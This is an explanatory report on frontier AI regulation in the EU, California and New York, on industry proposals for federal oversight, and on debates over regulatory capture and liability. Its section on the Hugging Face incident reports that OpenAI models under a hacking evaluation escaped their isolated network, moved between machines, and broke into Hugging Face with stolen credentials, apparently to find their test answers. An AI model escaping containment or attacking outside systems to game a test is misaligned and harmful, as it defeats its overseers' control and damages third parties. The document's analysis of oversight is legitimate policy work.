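Companies that had signed the code by August 2025 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which does not cover these duties.

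Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that a company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

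This is co-regulation, and it is firmer than the White House accord in that Meta could refuse to sign the code but would still be subject to the Act.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to an isolated network. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI linked it to the evaluation.

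California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests meant to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion did not apply, although KQED reported that it did. Even so, without physical injury or catastrophic harm, the incident would have counted only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

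Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED he still thought the law was strong. He had also written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. By September 2026, Wiener was saying Newsom should have chosen the original bill, according to Pho.

The EU had wider reporting rules, but they did little to inform legislators. Brando Benifei, who helped get the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

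### Investigations and fines so far

The best-known American investigations of the incident appear to rest mainly on older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI signed the White House accord the same day. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarises a Politico report and mentions state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy.

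It also mentions a binding agreement that Bonta signed with OpenAI when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. OpenAI had to make security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Bonta's power over the restructuring may therefore give him a better way to question OpenAI about this incident than the frontier-model law does.

Alabama has no comparable frontier law, but in August its attorney general, Steve Marshall, also sent OpenAI a subpoena. His office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". In the subpoena, Marshall cites a law on deceptive trade practices and asks for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The names could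 help investigators find witnesses, but employees may be less willing to raise concerns if they expect to be named.

In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of the most powerful models extra questions. It has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a scientific adviser to help with testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the EU, says the office was very cooperative before August and has been more demanding since.

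As of early December 2026, no fine under any of the three laws was publicly known. The number of incidents companies have reported is unknown because California keeps the reports confidential. California's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish their frameworks and explain any changes, but most leading companies had published frameworks before the law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found in a recent index cited by KQED that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. SB 53 makes such changes easier to see but does not forbid them.

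It is too early to judge whether these laws make AI safer. California's has been in force for less than a year, the EU has had enforcement powers for four months, and New York's hasn't taken effect. But the Hugging Face incident shows that California's definition of a reportable incident left out an attack that regulators clearly wanted to know about.

### Costs, thresholds and expertise

Critics disagree about whether SB 53 requires too much or too little. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises concerns about paperwork, since large developers must summarise the risks of their internal models every three months even if nothing has changed. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue should be able to afford this, and the law lets them propose another reasonable schedule. The foundation's stronger argument is that the summaries will be useless unless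 officials analyse them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and his own suspicions. The tips may be scarcer than supporters hoped. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that limited the law's special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

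Supporters think disclosure is a sensible first step. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state should first collect evidence, because early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. It also says California needs stronger outside assessment and better information about serious incidents. Some people involved in the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

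An Illinois law, SB 315, requires developers to use outside evaluators. Legislators removed this requirement from both the California and New York bills after industry opposed it.

The thresholds may go out of date sooner than the rest of the laws, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. If developers become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today, which is California's threshold, will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and fall outside California's law. It would stay above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for a little over two years. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more above the EU's, according to CSIS. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they use.

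The EU can respond by designating a smaller model. California's Department of Technology must recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Requiring legislative approval is slower, though it prevents an agency from extending its own powers.

Weak penalties are a more serious problem in the American laws. At its September 2025 revenue, Anthropic earned California's maximum fine in less than two hours, while the EU's maximum would have been about $150 million. An attorney general's lawsuit can cost a company far more than the fine through bad publicity and lost customers, but the pollution studies discussed earlier give reason to doubt that it always does.

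Officials may also lack the expertise to use their powers. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU's powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), although Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. A small team can still check whether a company has filed a report and hire outside experts for harder questions. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new office, which should make it easier to recruit specialists.

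California may soon go beyond disclosure. Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill, not yet law, to strengthen the rules and slow down AI development, CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reported in December.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Many opponents of state AI laws want Congress to override them, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the same order, he created a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal funds. In March 2026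 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would replace burdensome state ones.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding these statutes, so California's remained in force and New York's was still due to take effect in January.

The main argument for pre-emption is that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending around the country and that California and New York should not set policy for everyone. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue on constitutional grounds that states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, but that Congress should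 govern the national market. In their view, the proposals in California and New York risked imposing costs on other states that far outweighed the local benefits.

The frontier laws are a weak example of this problem. Most of the 1,000 bills concerned other uses of AI, and New York rewrote its law largely to match California's. A developer can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Both laws let the state accept incident reports filed under an equally strict federal rule. The constitutional argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that affected pig farmers in other states.

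A single national law could still be better if it kept the useful duties and gave a federal agency the power to check compliance. Pre-emption without such a law would leave American developers with voluntary commitments at home, while the EU continued to regulate the models they sell in Europe.

### What the laws say about partners

None of the three laws restricts which investors, suppliers or customers a developer may choose. Halden could sell to an abusive police force or give a foreign state's investment fund a large stake without breaking these laws, although export controls or other laws might stop it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring cloud companies to check who was renting enough computing power to train a powerful model.

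New York comes closest to a rule about partners. From January, a large developer must tell the state who owns it before operating a frontier model there. A private company has to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent or has owned that much in the past five years. If OpenAI is still private, it will have to name Microsoft, which held about 27 percent in late 2025. A listed company, which Anthropic has been since November, has to name only owners of 50 percent or more. The state can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file, but the law doesn't let it reject an investor.

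California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon bought a model from Halden and the contract prohibited publishing any test results, Halden could probably leave them out of its public report. The law also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would not have limited the surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support, as long as the government used them lawfully.

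## The companies' own proposals for federal oversight

Neither California nor New York lets an official test a frontier model and block its release. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for stronger oversight than those states provide, and Google published a white paper with its own plan. The companies broadly agreed that outsiders should check their models, but disagreed on who should do it and whether those outsiders could block a release.

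### Four plans from the summer of 2026

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks and with protection against political favouritism. Until then, Anthropic had concentrated on transparency laws such as California's, because Amodei feared that stricter rules written too early would miss the real dangers.

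Later that month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The industry would pay for it, a federal department would oversee it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed its procedures, and might also check the models themselves once FARO had technical standards to apply. Google's short summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits voluntary.

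OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched an international standards forum to G7 leaders in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He then set out the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. The United States would lead the forum, which would share the technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (Altman, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Within the United States, OpenAI wants the government's main testing body to be CAISI, the federal centre that tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI does not say whether CAISI should have the power to stop a release.

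Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July for a standards body like FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerages. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports.

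| | Amodei | Google | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | Left open, but the law would name the four risks | FARO, with federal experts | A US-led international forum | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
| Who tests | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | The developer, while auditors check its procedures | The forum would analyse risks; OpenAI wants CAISI to test in the US | The standards body |
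| Is testing compulsory? | Yes, above a computing threshold | Developers attest to their own tests; outside tests of models might become compulsory later | For those who want access to models and markets | Not at first |
| Who can block a release | The government | Nobody expressly, though FARO would verify safety practices before launch | The forum could withhold certification | Nobody at first; later the body might control access to the US market |
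| Who pays | Not stated | The industry | Not stated in Axios' account | The industry |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside scrutiny before release, a leading role for the United States, and rules limited to the few models that could cause a catastrophe. They differ mainly on whether that scrutiny should be mandatory. If Halden, the invented developer, trained a model that could shut down a power grid, an official could stop the release under Amodei's plan, while the first stage of Hassabis's plan would let Halden decline to share the model for review.

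Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes any such review and argues that a delay of even a month could cause the United States to lose its lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues.

### How FINRA disciplines its members

Members' fees fund FINRA. FINRA makes rules for brokerages, monitors trading for manipulation, and licenses individual brokers, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

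FINRA's investigators can demand documents and testimony when they suspect that a firm has misled its customers. Most cases end in a settlement. If the firm contests the charge, a FINRA hearing officer and usually two people from the industry decide the case. The firm can appeal first to a council within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then to the courts. It can't escape a penalty by resigning from FINRA, because it would lose its right to do business with the public.

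The SEC's supervision also limits FINRA's power. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably can't use that power without government review. An AI standards body that could shut a developer out of the market would face the same objection. Its supervising agency would need enough experts to review a decision quickly, or a wrongly excluded developer could lose months of sales while it waited.

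Supervision doesn't guarantee competence. Both FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's firm and missed his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. An AI body would also depend more on each member than FINRA does. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can risk offending most of them. If six developers shared the costs of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17 percent of its budget. A fee fixed by law would stop a developer from withholding its share during a dispute.

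Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis had hoped such a body would be operating before the end of the year, but Congress had not created one by early December.

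### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before the FAA certifies a new aircraft design, the maker has to show through engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets detailed safety standards. The FAA separately approves the maker's production system, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. The FAA can also ground a certified aircraft if a danger appears later.

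The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some of the work. Boeing employees checked much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. This saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best, but it puts them under pressure from their employer.

Boeing gave the MAX new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this, and MCAS was left out of the pilots' manual. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019 after faulty readings triggered the software. The two crashes killed 346 people.

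Boeing had a strong reason to keep training requirements low. A congressional investigation found that it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines. Congress had by then tightened the rules on delegation, requiring manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and allowing penalties for managers who interfere with employees doing the FAA's work.

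Flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating work, so delegation alone did not cause the crashes. Oversight failed because the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it when an important fact had changed. Google's plan has a similar weakness, because the developer itself would attest that it had tested a model properly. The auditors would see a standard set of documents, such as published descriptions of a model. If Halden made a model much better at hacking after writing those documents, the auditors might never learn of it.

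Google's proposal would also let a developer respond to an auditor's findings and propose repairs before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to FARO. Sending the report to FARO improves on the White House accord, which doesn't require the report to leave the company. But FARO would need the original findings as well as the corrected version to tell which developers repeatedly made the same mistakes.

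Google hopes other countries will automatically accept models that FARO has verified, which would save developers from repeating tests in every market. In March 2019, however, China, the European Union and others grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. Automatic acceptance would prevent that kind of independent decision unless foreign regulators could suspend acceptance in an emergency.

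### From testing models to slowing development

The summer plans mostly concerned checking models before release. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors.

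Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could hijack computers across the entire internet. This forecast could easily be wrong, but the incident did show models attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

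He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show that behaviour, so an extra year or two could produce useful safety research. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, as some banks do for government supervisors.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
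- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development of frontier models. The government could block risky training runs and releases. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

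The 90-day wait would matter most if development became very fast. Suppose Halden needs 120 days to build each new generation with the previous model's help. It can build about three generations a year without the wait and fewer than two with it. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, Halden could build twelve a year without the wait but only three with it. Even if building took no time, the wait would limit Halden to about four a year.

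These figures assume that every generation counts as "much stronger" than the last. Halden could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each just below the threshold. It could also keep working with its older model during the wait. A law would therefore have to apply the threshold to the total improvement since the last wait, and evaluators inside the company would have to check which models its researchers were using.

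### What a request for rules proves

Altman told the G7 that governments should set global standards. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* concluded that he was in effect admitting that his industry could not regulate itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (2026) reports that he urged leaders not to rely solely on AI companies. These requests are some evidence that self-governance is inadequate, but a company may also ask for a rule because the rule would hurt its competitors.

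A company's request for a rule is stronger evidence that self-governance is inadequate when the company would be unlikely to ask for the rule if self-governance worked well. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether self-governance is adequate. If the rule would help the company against competitors, the probability that the company asks for it might be 0.9 if self-governance is inadequate and 0.6 if it is adequate. The request should then raise the observer's estimate that self-governance is inadequate from 50 percent to only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. If the rule would seriously hurt the company, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.1, and the request should raise the estimate to 83 percent.

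Amodei's request for a power to block releases is closer to the kind of proposal that could hurt the company making it, since officials could use that power against Claude. Anthropic experienced such a shutdown shortly before or after he published the plan. The employees' letter may also be better evidence than their employers' statements, because most employees have less influence over the rules that would follow. But many of them own shares in their companies, so they still have a financial interest in those rules.

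Anthropic's behaviour is even more informative, because it wants a law to require a much longer wait than the 14 days it has promised to observe on its own. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei describing even a six-week delay as "very substantial". The most natural explanation is that a long wait would put one company at too great a disadvantage while its competitors keep going. This supports the inference for restraint that would set a developer back in a race, but not for everything a developer does. A company doesn't need a law to make it hire a good security team, for example.

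### Regulatory capture

In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports the bluntest reply to Amodei's September essay, from David Sacks. Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier, but to stop asking for anything in return. He accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said fears about AI were becoming "a panic". He later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

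Sacks is right that Anthropic can slow down without permission, but his answer doesn't address the race. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, customers may move to OpenAI and the dangerous model arrives anyway. If the two companies agree to wait, they may break the law he wants to keep.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, makes a more detailed case in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but doesn't want a few large Silicon Valley companies to write them. His best example is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC recognised three firms as official raters of bonds and published no criteria for becoming a fourth. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. The three firms later gave their top rating to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

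Gomez also cites a 1985 European exemption from competition law for carmakers. They had argued that modern cars were so complex and important for safety that manufacturers should control who sold and repaired them. AI developers similarly cite safety when they ask for permission to coordinate. But Cohere competes with these developers and would gain if their plans failed, so its motives deserve the same scrutiny as theirs.

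The rating agencies illustrate the risks of keeping a closed list of approved evaluators and of letting clients choose and pay their own. Anthropic has proposed assigning evaluators to developers at random as one remedy. Halden would still pay for the test but could not shop around for the easiest evaluator. A public procedure for licensing new evaluators would address the problem of the closed list.

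*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the Civil Aeronautics Board as another example. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Airlines captured it, and in 40 years it never approved a new major carrier. Congress abolished the board but kept the FAA, which regulates safety. This history is a good reason to keep an AI safety regulator from controlling prices and market entry, but a weaker reason to have no regulator.

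Some people want more public control because they distrust the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked to slow it down. Amodei himself wrote in June that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully "to either governments or companies".

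### Which provisions would favour incumbents

Any fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small company. If certification costs $5 million a year, that is 0.25 percent of Halden's $2 billion in sales but 10 percent of a start-up's $50 million. Axios similarly notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process. Open-source developers may have no revenue to pay for certification.

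Some thresholds can protect small developers better than others. Google would start with California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and later replace it with a test of dangerous capabilities. Most start-ups would fall below California's threshold. A new company that built a frontier model with relatively little computation might also fall below it, but would face the full process once the capability test applied. That would be fair if its model were as dangerous as larger developers' models, though public funding for its first test would prevent the cost from keeping it out of the market.

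Industry seats on FARO's board are a greater risk. Google also suggests drawing on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers. These developers could make their own expensive methods the standard even if a cheaper test worked as well. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer to help with standards, but giving governments and civil society a place in the process. A competitor outside the Forum should also have a place.

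Altman's forum would give incumbents another advantage if it rewarded countries with access to the best models. OpenAI and a few other companies own those models, so a country that wanted access would have reason to accept rules that suited those companies.

If a limit on the pace of AI development makes every developer wait, the leader is more likely to stay ahead. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But if the limit applies only to the strongest models, competitors can use the wait to catch up. The rule would then burden the leader most, and checking whether a rule does so is one way to tell a safety measure from protection for incumbents.

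### Punishing harm afterwards

Some opponents of direct regulation still want companies held responsible for harm. Art Gilliland, the chief executive of a cybersecurity company, argues in CyberScoop's *The AI security race needs accountability, not overregulation* that governments should leave developers free to innovate and impose serious consequences when irresponsible ones cause harm. He thinks rigid rules encourage companies to meet requirements instead of improving security. His example of responsible conduct is Anthropic's decision to delay the wider release of Mythos so that early users could find vulnerabilities.

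Amodei gives this argument some unexpected support. Drawing on Anthropic's safety framework, he warns that a company following a fixed list of requirements could easily spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on things that matter little and miss some of the largest risks.

Liability lets developers choose how to prevent harm. If Halden finds a cheaper test that prevents the same accidents, it can use it without asking a regulator. Liability works best when harm is easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. It works badly if a model helps start an epidemic, because the victims may never discover which model was involved. Gilliland's penalties would also come too late, because they would depend on demonstrated harm.

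Relying on liability doesn't remove the need for public rules. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, point out that legislatures and courts have to decide who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. The European Union treats standalone software as a product under its strict liability rules from 9 December 2026, so an injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. The EU has kept the AI Act's duties alongside those rules.

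A bill in Ohio would combine liability with checks before an accident. The state would license private organisations to verify AI systems, and if a developer passed, judges would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman favour this approach and want the government to be able to revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers. The presumption would give developers a reason to submit to testing without making it compulsory, but it could leave victims worse off if a verifier had passed a dangerous model too easily.
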